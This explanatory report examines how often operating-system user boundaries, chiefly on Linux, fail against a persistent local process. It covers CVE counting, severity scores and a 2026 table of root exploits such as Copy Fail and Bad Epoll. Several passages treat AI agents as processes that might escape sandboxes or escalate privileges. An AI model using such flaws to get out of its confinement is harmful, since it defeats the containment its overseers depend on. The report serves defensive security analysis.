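# How often operating system user boundaries fail against a determined local process

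## What does a user account protect, and what counts as a failure?

A user account is the identity under which an operating system runs a person's programs and stores their files. Linux, Windows and macOS let many accounts share one machine. They separate these accounts with a user boundary, which keeps each account's programs away from other accounts' files and running programs, and from control of the machine.

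Separate user accounts date from when a computer cost too much to serve one person. Universities and hosting companies still rely on them to protect strangers who share a machine from one another. An ordinary server also runs its web site and its database under separate accounts, so that someone who breaks into one does not automatically get access to the other. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview feature of Windows 11 that gives an AI agent, a program that acts on a person's behalf, a standard account separate from that person's own. Whether such an account is enough to contain the agent depends on how often a program running in one gets around its restrictions.

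### How the kernel tells users apart

Every running program, or process, has a set of integer user IDs. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, the real user ID records who owns the process, and the effective user ID normally determines what the process may do when it asks for a file, a block of shared memory or another shared resource. A new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, so whatever a program launches normally runs under the same account. Each file also has its owner's user ID and a record of who may read, change or run it.

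The kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the two. Ordinary programs run in a restricted processor mode, in which they cannot control the disk directly or access another program's memory, while the kernel runs in an unrestricted mode. To open a file, a program must therefore send a request to the kernel through a fixed entry point, known as a system call, and the kernel either opens the file or returns an error. Sending data over the network and stopping another process work the same way.

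The root account on Linux and macOS passes nearly all of these checks, and the nearest equivalent on Windows is SYSTEM. Whoever controls such an account controls the whole machine. Moving from an ordinary account to root or SYSTEM on the same machine is called local privilege escalation.

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists what the Linux developers undertake to protect. An ordinary user can keep stored files, memory, process activity and communications private from other ordinary users. A user without special privileges cannot alter the kernel, change what other users see of the file system, grant rights they do not have, or crash or freeze the machine. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a security breach, while a bug that becomes useful only after some other breach is classed as a weakness. According to Tarreau (2026), in *History log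 of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, this recent document was written because automated bug-finding tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which described ordinary bugs.

A user account is meant to prevent more than escape. Crashing the machine breaks one of its guarantees, even though the program gains no access by doing so. A program that reads another user's mail has crossed the user boundary, even if it never becomes root. The best-known failures do end in root access, which includes all the other kinds of access.

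Microsoft's servicing criteria set out which failures it intends to fix with security updates. Under the Windows user boundary, as the criteria define it, a user should not be able to access or tamper with another user's code and data without authorisation. The criteria list separate boundaries for the kernel, processes and login sessions, as well as things that people mistake for boundaries. An administrator's program that reaches the kernel has not crossed a security boundary, because administrators can already switch off security features and remove updates. User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes, is only an additional layer of protection, and Microsoft does not by default issue updates for ways around it. A fair test of the Windows user boundary therefore has to start from a standard account.

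### A program that is already inside

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the usual defence at the time as a barrier around the machine and its users, all of whom were cleared for everything on it. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share a machine and write programs on it. A malicious user among them would already be inside the barrier, with permission. Anderson concluded that the defence had to be in the part of the system that controls running programs. He said that nobody should be able to tamper with this part, that every request should go through it, and that it should be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

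Existing systems failed the last condition badly. Anderson gave the example of GCOS III, an operating system that, with its supporting software, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which he thought was far too many to check. The Linux kernel today has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine runs only part of them. Anderson also reported that no known "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, had yet failed. He cautioned that although a successful break-in shows that a flaw exists, a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. The same is true of modern tests, including those where the tester is an AI agent.

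A determined local process is a program that already runs under an ordinary account and keeps trying to gain more access. It is the modern form of Anderson's malicious user. It might be malware, a stranger's code in a company's automated build system, or an AI agent working on a task, and the operating system enforces the same boundary whatever the motive.

A local process has a much easier task than a remote attacker, who must first find a way to run code and can reach only the services that listen on the network. The local process can make any system call its account allows and send requests to every privileged service on the machine.

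A determined local process can also retry a failed attack. Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw from 2016, depended on timing, so an attack could fail or need several attempts, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). That is a real obstacle for an attacker with one brief chance, but only a delay for a process that runs all week, unless a failed attempt crashes the machine or draws attention. The Linux developers exclude attacks that need something like billions of tries because ordinary monitoring would notice them long before they succeeded, though this assumes that somebody is monitoring.

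A determined process can also wait for an opportunity. Some flaws work only when conditions on the machine are right. *Ubuntu snap flaw lets local users hijack root access* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one in Ubuntu's desktop software that gives an ordinary user root under specific timing conditions. Other flaws are not yet known. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists eight ways to get from an ordinary account to root, dated between 18 May and 3 July 2026, all with public exploit code. These are not disclosure dates (the first entry had been public since April), so they don't give a yearly rate. All eight had fixes, but on any machine whose owner had not kept up with them, a process that could do nothing at the start of that spring would have had several public methods to try by the middle of summer.

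### Three routes through the boundary

The most direct route is a flaw in the kernel. All kernel code runs with full privilege, so a mistake outside the code that compares user IDs can still defeat the comparison. Copy Fail, a flaw that became public in April 2026, was in code that provides encryption services to programs. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the flaw allowed an ordinary local user to become root on many Linux distributions released since 2017.

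A local process can also cross the boundary through programs that run with more privilege than the person using them. Ordinary users need such programs to change their own passwords or install updates. Some are set-user-ID programs, which run with the rights of the account that owns the program file. Others are background services that run as root and take requests from all users. A flaw in one of these programs can break the boundary even when the kernel performs every check correctly, because the kernel receives the request from a process that has the right to make it.

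One example is Ubuntu's snap-confine, a security component that builds the restricted environment in which applications in Ubuntu's "snap" format run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ubuntu snap-confine Vulnerability Enables Local Root Access* (2026) reports a flaw, published in July, that gave any local user root on default installations of three Ubuntu Desktop releases. The same researchers had disclosed another flaw in snap-confine four months earlier. Telekom Security's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* (2026) describes an April 2026 privilege escalation across several distributions through PackageKit, a service that graphical software centres use to install packages. The Fedora fix came as a new version of PackageKit, so an owner who updated only the kernel would have remained vulnerable.

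The remaining route is configuration. An administrator may leave a password in a file that every account can read, or give ordinary users write access to a debugging interface. These mistakes are not errors in the code, so the Linux developers do not treat them as kernel vulnerabilities. They also exclude out-of-date kernels, since keeping the system current is the administrator's job. *Documentation*, a text on the Linux kernel mailing list, likewise treats a report as urgent only if the bug gives an attacker a capability he should not have on a correctly configured production system.

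That rule is sensible for deciding what kernel developers should fix, but it is too narrow for estimating how often the boundary fails in practice, because a process that gets root through an old kernel or a careless setting still has root. Counts of kernel flaws exclude careless settings, which may well be the most common of the three on poorly maintained machines.

### Whose code must be wrong?

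Besides user accounts, the usual ways to confine a program are containers, microVMs and full virtual machines. The simplest way to compare all four is by whose code must be flawed for the program to escape.

For a plain user account, the answer is the kernel or any privileged program within reach. A configuration mistake will also do.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. It hides most of the host's files and services, including many privileged programs an attacker could otherwise reach. But its processes still send requests to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can be enough to break the container's isolation. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) warns that an attacker could use Copy Fail to escape from a compromised container to its host. Microsoft advises against relying on shared-kernel Windows containers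 to separate hostile customers, and recommends hypervisor-isolated containers instead.

A full virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Software called the hypervisor runs it and, with help from the processor, isolates it from other virtual machines. A program that becomes root inside the virtual machine still controls nothing outside it. To reach beyond it, the program must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that emulates disks, network cards and other devices. If the program gains control of the host, this is called a virtual machine escape.

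A microVM is also a virtual machine with its own kernel, but it emulates very few devices, so it starts fast and exposes less code than a full virtual machine. Escaping it requires a bug in the same kinds of code.

Copy Fail affected these designs differently. It worked against the kernel inside a virtual machine or microVM as it did anywhere else, but the CERT Coordination Center found that an attacker could not use it directly to reach the host. Hypervisors can fail too. A July 2026 entry in the Wisconsin tracker covers a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, that the university classes as an escape. All four designs also depend on the processor. The Linux developers assume that it behaves as specified and offer only best-effort protection when it does not.

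Anderson long ago distinguished a shared operating system, in which everyone uses one kernel, from a shared machine, in which each user gets a virtual machine with its own operating system. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) sets out a similar range for agents, from restricted processes and sessions with distinct user accounts to virtual machines in the cloud. MicroVMs for higher-risk work were still on Microsoft's roadmap in June 2026. Microsoft said it planned them because research shows that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes.

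### Four events that people call a failure

A report that "Linux has been broken" can mean that a flaw exists, that someone has published it, that someone has shown a working attack, or that an intruder has used one on a particular machine. All four happened with Copy Fail, which existed for years before anyone published it and was used by an intruder within days of a working attack being shown.

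The flaw entered the kernel in 2017 and went undiscovered for about nine years. The time between a flaw's arrival in the code and its discovery is called its hidden period. According to UCLA, the kernel's security team received a report on 23 March 2026, and a fix entered the main source code on 1 April. The flaw received its CVE, the number that identifies a vulnerability in public records, on 22 April. It was disclosed on 29 April, and within a day an exploit was online that reliably gave root on the distributions tested.

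Evidence that Copy Fail was being exploited came almost at once. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) notes, but the entry doesn't give a number of victims. Microsoft had by then seen only limited activity, mostly people testing the public exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of 'Copy Fail' Linux Vulnerability Begins* (2026). By early May, the exploit had clearly been shown to work, but the number of machines broken into was unknown.

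Even specialists can confuse the publication of exploit code with exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected dated evidence on exploited vulnerabilities of every kind, not only local ones. In their first measurement, 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this reduced the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. They also point out that published exploit code does not always work, so a "demonstrated exploit" should mean an attack that its finder or an independent tester has shown to succeed. In their corrected data, fewer than 1% of about 418,000 CVE records had any evidence of exploitation. The true share is probably higher because some attacks go unrecorded.

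How often the user boundary fails depends on which event counts as a failure. If the existence of a flaw counts, the boundary is almost always failing, because most Linux systems had Copy Fail for years and their owners had no way of knowing. Published flaws are easy to count per year, but the count rises when people search harder, and it includes flaws that no one could turn into an attack. Owners care most about break-ins, but the number of break-ins depends on how many attackers there are and whom they target, and the records are poor.

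Demonstrated exploits are the most useful thing to count for a determined local process, because we assume the attacker is already on the machine and trying, and it only needs a method that works on the software there. A yearly count should be paired with the exposure window, which runs from the publication of an exploit, or of enough detail to build one, until the fix is running on the machine. Two machines can face the same eight exploits in a year, one for a few days in total and the other for months. These two figures cover n-days, which are flaws that are already public or fixed but remain on unpatched machines. They leave out zero-days, for which no fix is available. A process that can find its own flaws can use some zero-days too, and public counts don't include those until somebody else discovers them.

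## What do vulnerability counts measure?

Most public counts of security flaws count CVEs, which are numbered so that vendors, researchers and system owners can be sure they mean the same flaw. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* describes how a flaw gets its number. Someone who finds a possible vulnerability reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may issue numbers for an agreed set of products. Software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and bug bounty companies can all become authorities. The authority reserves a number and later publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. If the record proves to be a mistake, the authority marks it as rejected but leaves it on the list.

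A bug can receive a CVE number without anyone showing a working attack. The authorities that assign the numbers also differ in which bugs they think deserve one, so a project with a thousand CVEs may be no less secure than one with fifty and may just number more of its bugs.

### What a severity score adds

Security teams usually rank CVEs by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Most people quote the base score, which combines fixed ratings of the attack and the damage it does. The attack ratings cover whether it needs network, local or physical access, how complex it is, what privileges it requires beforehand and whether another person has to take part. The damage ratings cover the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, noted in a guide to version 4 that the base score measures severity and shouldn't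 be used alone to assess risk.

For the Linux kernel, the score does not separate severe flaws from mild ones very well. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 kernel CVEs and found scores for 58% of them. In each of the six long-term kernel versions they examined, about 97% or more of the scored flaws were rated "local", and about 95% or more were rated "low privileges". Outside databases, not the kernel's developers, assign these ratings using a nearly fixed template, so the ratings are weak evidence that a determined local process could use nearly every kernel CVE.

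The damage ratings vary more. Almost all the scored flaws could seriously affect availability, for example by crashing the machine. A flaw that gives root access should have a high integrity rating, but only 26% to 30% of the scored flaws in each version had one.

Alsawaf (2026), a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, pointed out in the mailing-list message *Re* that Copy Fail scored 7.8. LinuxSecurity's *Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2025* lists the same score for a webcam driver flaw that an attacker can use only with a malicious USB device. An owner who sorted by score would have had no reason to fix Copy Fail first.

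Scores are also becoming scarcer. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists every CVE. NIST used to aim to add a score and a list of affected products to each one. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and since April 2026 the agency has prioritized the CVEs it thinks most likely to have a widespread impact. Even before that, only 605 of the 1,953 CVEs for the newest long-term kernel version that Przymus and colleagues examined had a score.

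### What the catalogue of exploited flaws adds

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It has at least 1,371 entries covering all kinds of products, compared with several hundred thousand CVEs. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that somebody has used it against a system without the owner's permission, and owners can take a clear action, such as installing an update. Published exploit code and scanning for vulnerable machines are not enough evidence of use.

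CISA counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, including attempts on machines that turned out not to be vulnerable and on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. An entry therefore shows that attackers are making real attempts to exploit a flaw, but not that they have compromised anyone's machine with it.

A flaw's absence from the catalogue is harder to interpret. Local privilege escalation usually happens after an intruder has got in, and an intruder who becomes root can delete the logs that would have shown how they did it. Some flaws that attackers use must be missing from the catalogue for that reason, though nobody knows how many.

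### How the Linux kernel changed its own statistics

Until 2024, other organisations assigned CVE numbers to Linux kernel flaws, and the kernel's developers mostly avoided CVEs. On 13 February 2024, the kernel project became the numbering authority for its own code. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but this is often unclear when the bug is fixed. The team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies as a potential security issue.

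Jones (2024), a member of the team, writes in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* that people take that wording too literally. A fix for a broken LED driver would never get a CVE number, but crashes, data leaks and memory errors qualify. At first, three developers read every change that went into the stable kernels and voted on it. A change with three votes got a CVE, and one with two votes got a second review. They assigned CVEs to 863 of 16,514 changes, about 5%. They did not rate severity, because a flaw that is unreachable on one machine may be easy to exploit on another, and a minor flaw can be one step in a longer attack.

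The Linux kernel CVE team normally assigns a CVE number only after a fix has reached a stable kernel, so kernel CVE counts consist almost entirely of n-days (vulnerabilities that already have a fix).

CVE counts from before the new policy can't be usefully compared with later ones. TuxCare's *A Look at 3 Months of Linux Kernel CVEs* counted 1,005 CVEs from 2006 to 2018, and 2,039 between 13 February and 31 May 2024. The rate rose about ninetyfold, from about 77 a year to 19 a day, but the kernel had not become ninety times worse. Part of the surge came from fixes that developers had made in the past. In the slides *Linux CVE workgroup*, Melotti (2025), a Google engineer, put the normal rate at about 20 CVEs a month before the change and 60 a week after it, plus more than 1,300 for these older fixes.

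Those extra CVEs also distort the counts for earlier years, because the team dated many of them by the year of the fix. TuxCare found that only 880 of the 2,039 had 2024 in their number, while 664 had 2021. A chart of kernel CVEs by the year in their number will therefore show a jump in 2021 that wasn't visible at the time.

### From 500 per release to nearly 2,000

Counts since early 2024 are easier to compare with one another, and they contain another jump. Shortly before a talk in September 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels and is on the CVE team, posted a slide that charts CVEs for each kernel release from 6.9 to 7.2. The text of his post does not give the totals, so the figures in circulation are other people's readings of the chart.

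The reports agree on about 500 CVEs per release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19. For 7.0, TechSpot (2026) reported around 1,000 and Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* roughly 1,200. For 7.2, the reports range from 1,500 to nearly 2,000. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives both 1,500 for 7.2 and nearly 2,000 as of 1 September, probably because the total was still growing as the team worked through fixes that were already out. The overall shape of the chart is not in doubt. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, replied that he had a similar plot, and Kroah-Hartman was glad that the two matched.

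A new kernel comes out every nine or ten weeks. At 500 CVEs per release, that makes a little under 3,000 a year, which fits Melotti's 60 a week. At 2,000 per release, it would be more than 10,000 a year.

Over shorter periods, CVE counts reflect reviewers' schedules more than the kernel. In July 2026 the team published more than 400 CVEs on one Sunday. Kroah-Hartman explained in *Re*, posted to a security mailing list as Greg KH (2026), that the CVEs had been waiting for weeks while he was at conferences and on holiday.

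### Old flaws or new ones?

The slide counts each flaw under the release that fixed it, as a commenter on gregkh's post observed, but the flaw may have entered the kernel many years earlier. So a rising line could mean that developers are writing worse code or that people are finding more existing flaws.

Most of the evidence suggests that the count rose because more bugs were found, not because more were introduced. The count at least doubled from 6.19 to the next release, 7.0, but the amount of new code did not. *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*, an LWN report reposted by LinuxBot, puts the number of changes added in the main intake period for 7.2 at 13,412. That was the busiest such period since 6.7 in 2024, which took in 15,418 changes, yet the releases soon after 6.7 had only about 500 CVEs each. The search for bugs, however, had changed a great deal. TechSpot reports that AI tools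 caught most of the bugs in recent releases, and that security reports to the kernel's maintainers rose from two or three a week in 2024 to five to ten a day in 2026.

The flaws are also mostly old. Kroah-Hartman says that 5.15, released in 2021, introduced more of the known CVEs than any other release. In an exchange with Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, Kroah-Hartman described the surge as the fixing of "lots of old debt", though he warned that figures from before 2024 are hard to compare. Przymus and colleagues, whose data predate the surge, found a median of 5.4 years between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it. The gap was more than a year in 89% of cases. They counted a flaw once for each version it affected, and their introduction dates are approximate, but no plausible correction would make these flaws new.

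However, the age of discovered flaws is weaker evidence than it seems. When searching is slow, most flaws found in any year will be old, even if developers are adding new ones just as fast.

Kroah-Hartman expects the surge to pass. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, slides for a 2026 talk, he attributed it to decades of underinvestment and compared it to the arrival of fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks. He predicted "a rough 18 months", and on the mailing list he said it would last at least that long. Maintainers are also reducing the number of flaws by deleting code. Earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and the subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line, which between them had dozens of CVEs.

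The less hopeful reading is that developers add flaws to the kernel about as fast as they remove them. Przymus and colleagues examined 23 large changes that had introduced flaws and found that nearly all were new features or rewrites, which developers produce continually, and that most were competent work. Alsawaf traced four of the nine most serious flaws in a July 2026 batch to version 6.10 or later, so the flawed code was at most about two years old. Nine flaws are too few to give a rate, but they show that serious flaws were still being added recently.

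An example with invented numbers shows how the two readings fit together. Suppose the kernel has 20,000 undiscovered flaws, each release adds 500, and people find 2.5% of the total per release. That is also 500, so the total stays level. If better tools then raise the share to 10%, the count rises to 2,000 per release. It falls as fewer flaws remain, reaching about 1,150 after eight more releases, or roughly a year and a half. It eventually returns to 500, because people cannot keep finding more flaws than developers add, and the number of undiscovered flaws settles at 5,000.

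In this model, the height of the surge depends on the backlog and on how hard people search, and the count finally settles at the rate of new flaws. The real count was still rising at 7.2, so it is too early to know where it will settle. Tools that keep improving would also delay the fall. The number of flaws remaining in a kernel matters most to somebody running it today, and counts of discoveries don't measure it directly.

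### From a CVE to a working attack

Few of the 2,000 or so CVEs in a release would help a program running under an ordinary account. Several people have estimated parts of the drop from all CVEs to those used in real attacks, but they studied different sets of flaws, so multiplying their percentages would not give a meaningful rate.

Most CVEs are irrelevant to a given machine because it doesn't have the flawed code. The kernel's source covers a vast range of hardware and features, and more than half of the CVEs that TuxCare counted in 2024 were in drivers. Greg KH advised owners to compare the files that each fix changes with the files in their own kernel. This normally leaves about 10% of the total, though that figure is an experienced maintainer's rule of thumb, not a measurement. At that rate, Linux 7.2 would leave an ordinary machine with 150 to 200 CVEs to consider.

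There is no good figure for how many of those a local user can reach. The "local" rating in CVSS covers nearly everything, and Melotti complains that it does not distinguish a local process from a virtual machine. He helps run a group of companies that records, for each flaw, whether an attacker needs special privileges and what the attacker would gain. By December 2025 the group had analysed 704 CVEs, a small part of the total, and Melotti gives no breakdown of the results. Amazon's cloud business has rated kernel CVEs for its own machines for two years. *Kernel CVEs at AWS Scale* (Johnson, Bouron and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk abstract, promises a comparison of those ratings with CVSS but gives no numbers.

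Alsawaf came closer by having several of Anthropic's Claude models sort through every kernel CVE published in roughly the first three weeks of July 2026, which cost about $192. Cheaper models filtered out the obvious cases, and a stronger one analyzed the rest.

| Stage of Alsawaf's triage | CVEs left |
|---|---|
| All kernel CVEs published from 1 July 2026 | 481 |
| After a check of each record's basic details | 267 |
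| After a reading of each fix | 63 |
| After a close analysis of the source code | 27 |
| After attempts to refute each finding, and a final ranking | 9 |

Alsawaf judged that none of the nine was an emergency for Linux users in general. Five were remote attacks and one was a virtual machine escape. Only three, or 0.6% of the batch, would help a process already running on the machine, and each needed a particular feature to be in use.

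For a machine that is behind on its updates, 0.6% is probably too low. The models dismissed some flaws partly because a fix already existed, including one in the KVM hypervisor that they rated as having real potential for escalation. But nearly every kernel CVE has a fix by the time it gets a number, and a fix doesn't protect a machine until it is installed. The models also dismissed at least two memory errors that are reachable on a default system, because they found no complete route to root. A more determined attacker might find one. On the other hand, the nine are only assessments. Nobody built the attacks, and the models had first rated two other flaws as useful for local privilege escalation before a second look at the code changed the rating.

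No published figure gives the share of kernel CVEs with a demonstrated exploit. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because nobody has tried to exploit most of these flaws, and one without an exploit may be harmless or simply untested.

CISA added seven Linux kernel flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, by LinuxSecurity's count. Four require a malicious USB device, which leaves three that a program running under an ordinary account could use. The kernel project was issuing about 3,000 CVEs a year at the time, so CISA added about one such flaw for every thousand new CVEs. The two figures cover different flaws, though, because one of the three dated from 2021 and another from 2023. CISA listed the older one more than four years after its disclosure. With a similar delay, some of the flaws that the kernel team numbered in 2026 may not enter the catalogue until 2030.

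## How often has an ordinary Linux account been turned into root?

Nobody keeps a complete list of working root exploits for Linux. Several partial lists, made for different purposes, together cover about twenty years. They contain far fewer flaws than the CVE records, but somebody has demonstrated a working attack for nearly every flaw they include.

### Two decades of partial records

In 2010, Nelhage reviewed the Linux root flaws that had attracted the most attention since 2006 and listed seven, or about 1.4 a year. He left out "a large number of smaller ones" that people had found quickly or that affected fewer default configurations, so his list approximates the flaws that worked on ordinary machines. At least two had been in the kernel since the 2.4 series, which began in 2001, and developers had fixed and then reintroduced another. Some people had known about a few of the flaws for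 years before they were announced. Nelhage suspected that researchers were getting better at finding flaws, but he saw no clear sign that developers were adding fewer. The surge in CVEs in 2026 raises the same doubt.

Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *SoK*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, collected 121 public exploits for 102 kernel flaws, ignoring anything released before 2015. If their collection runs to 2025, that is about ten flaws a year. They give no yearly totals, so we can't tell whether the rate has changed. The true number is higher, because they considered only attacks in which an ordinary local user corrupts the kernel's memory, and they excluded attacks that depend on the processor's behaviour or on file systems. Exploits that governments and criminals keep to themselves are also missing from the count. Hu and colleagues argue that this gap does not affect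 their assessment of the kernel's defences, because public researchers have already revealed many of the same techniques.

Google's prize programme provides stronger evidence that an exploit works, because the researcher has to break into a machine that Google runs and retrieve a secret, called a flag. Google added this kind of contest to its reward programme in 2020. In 2023 it reported 42 Linux kernel exploit submissions, about 14 a year, and said it had paid $1.8 million in total. In the year before the report, 60% of the submissions attacked one component, io_uring, which speeds up reading and writing data. Google then limited the use of io_uring in its own products and moved the kernel prizes into a new programme, kernelCTF.

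*Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that researchers had used kernelCTF to prove about 130 flaws exploitable by October 2026. That is about 40 a year if the count starts in 2023, or about 20 a year if it includes the earlier contest.

### What a prize programme can count

The contest's rules affect these figures. Under an early version, Google offered three kinds of target: a recent long-term kernel, a kernel with experimental defences, and the kernel Google uses in its cloud products. One flaw could win a prize on each, so the number of submissions can exceed the number of flaws. If one fix closed several flaws, Google treated them as one.

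The rules also limited how many exploits could win. Google replaced the long-term kernel every two to four weeks and paid only for the first successful attack on each version, so that target could have only 13 to 26 winners a year, however many working exploits researchers had. Google also disabled io_uring on that target, and a packet-filtering component on newer versions. A researcher with an exploit for either had to try another target, but an ordinary server might well have both enabled.

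Google's prizes were larger for exploits that would be more useful to a determined local attacker. The base prize for the long-term kernel was $21,337. Google added $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it did not need user namespaces, and $20,000 if the flaw was a zero-day. User namespaces are a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user act as root inside a private sandbox, and many distributions allow it by default. An exploit that also worked on Google's cloud kernel could earn another $21,000. These sums total $92,337, which is what Google paid for each of two flaws in 2026, Bad Epoll and GhostLock. If the amounts had not changed, both exploits met all these conditions.

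The dates in kernelCTF lag behind the exploits themselves. Google recommends that researchers wait 30 days after a flaw becomes public before they publish the exploit, and it doesn't process the prize until they have published. The team at Seoul National University that found Bad Epoll reported it to the kernel's developers on 17 February 2026, with a working exploit. The developers' first fix was incomplete, and the flaw remained an exploitable zero-day until the final fix arrived about two months later, on 24 April. It did not appear in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's tracker until 3 July.

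### The flaws of 2026

The table below lists Linux flaws from 2026, starting with Copy Fail, that have a demonstrated exploit. Many of the entries up to early July come from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's tracker. Its dates can be weeks later than the first disclosure, so the table marks them with "by". The tracker's information on attacks also stops in July.

| Flaw | Public in 2026 | Hidden for | Systems affected | Special conditions | Exploit public | Attacks seen |
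|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | 9 years | Many distributions since 2017 | Kernel's encryption interface | Yes | Yes |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | About 9 years | Nearly all major distributions | IPsec or RxRPC networking | Yes | None by July |
| Fragnesia | By 19 May | Unclear | Unclear | As for Dirty Frag | Yes | None by July |
| Dirty Decrypt | By 19 May | Unclear | Unclear | RxRPC networking | Yes | None by July |
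| PinTheft | By 20 May | Unclear | Unclear | RDS networking | Yes | None by July |
| CIFSwitch | By 28 May | Unclear | Unclear | Tools for Windows file shares | Yes | None by July |
| DirtyClone | Late June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | None by July |
| pedit COW | By 30 June | Unclear | Unclear | Traffic-control module | Yes | None by July |
| Bad Epoll | By 3 July | 3 years | Desktops, servers, recent Android phones | None | Yes | Yes |
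| GhostLock | 7 July | 15 years | All major distributions | None | Detailed write-up | None known |
| ZcopyReaper | 8 September | 8 years | Shown on openSUSE | RDS networking | Yes | None known |
| 17 to 21 others announced with it | 8 September | Unclear | Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, Android and others | Various | Yes | None known |
| CVE-2026-53266 | By 18 September | Unclear | Unclear | Network-bridge filtering | Yes | Yes |
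| DirtyAH6, TUNderflow, PPPoEject | 18 September | 10 to 21 years | Kernels without the summer's fixes | User namespaces | Yes | None at release |
| DiagSpill | 18 September | 10 to 21 years | Kernels without the summer's fixes | SCTP networking | Yes | None at release |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | 20 October | Unclear | AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian, Ubuntu | Probably user namespaces | Yes | None by 24 October |
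| NFS2ROOT (remote) | 25 November | 12 years | Linux file servers | Reachable NFS 4.1 or 4.2 service | Yes | None known |

Two more local flaws belong in the count. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports a zero-day in the kernel's network scheduler that gives root. *Четыре старые ошибки Linux получили рабочие эксплойты для root* (Antipov, 2026) reports that SCTPhantom, a flaw in the networking protocol SCTP, had been in the kernel for 18 years and also gives root.

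The size of the batch announced on 8 September is uncertain. Tan (2026), in *Linux kernel LPEs*, announced ZcopyReaper "and 20 more" on a security mailing list for the company Nebula Security. Antipov (2026), in *Патчи уже есть, эксплойты тоже*, found 22 CVE numbers in the message, while the news site OpenNet picked out 18 flaws that lead to root. Antipov considers 18 a figure from a retelling, not the size of the whole release. CVE-2026-53266 may also be among the 22, because the batch includes flaws in network bridging.

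NFS2ROOT is a remotely exploitable flaw, included in the table because it gives the attacker root. It is in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026) reports that anyone who can reach the service can attack it without an account. Claessens (2026), in *Linux : une faille critique vieille de 12 ans*, credits the discovery to a researcher at France's national cybersecurity agency, and Faisal (2026), in *NFS2ROOT*, reports that a working exploit is public. A program running under an ordinary account can use the flaw only if it can reach such a server.

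Another remote flaw, from October, affects servers that use MPTCP, a variant of TCP. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it to run commands as root. The local rate below excludes both flaws.

### Which machines could a local process take over?

The conditions matter more than the number of rows. Most machines never use the networking protocols RxRPC, RDS and SCTP, although a distribution may still supply the code. Removing the relevant module protects a machine from the flaw, so a program has to try something else.

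The need for user namespaces is a weaker obstacle because so many distributions allow them. Three of the four flaws that the researcher Asim Manizada published on 18 September need them, according to The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026). The fourth, DiagSpill, needs only the SCTP module. Manizada tuned his exploits to particular kernel builds, so a program that reused them on a different kernel would probably fail at first. The exploits can also crash a machine. In his tests, though, SELinux and AppArmor, which further restrict what programs may do, did not stop the attacks by themselves.

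*Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the support company TuxCare used the public exploit for ZDI-CAN-33367 to get root on nine releases of four distributions, including Debian 13 and Ubuntu 26.04. The flaw had neither a CVE number nor a merged fix when the exploit came out, so a count based on CVEs would have missed it at that time. Restricting user namespaces should block the exploit, but TuxCare had not confirmed this.

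The flaws that affect the most systems need no unusual setup. Bad Epoll, for example, is in a core feature that programs use to wait for input and output, and Android depends on that feature too. Only about ten of the roughly 130 kernelCTF flaws are candidates for taking over Android phones, because most of the others are in optional parts of the kernel that Android leaves out.

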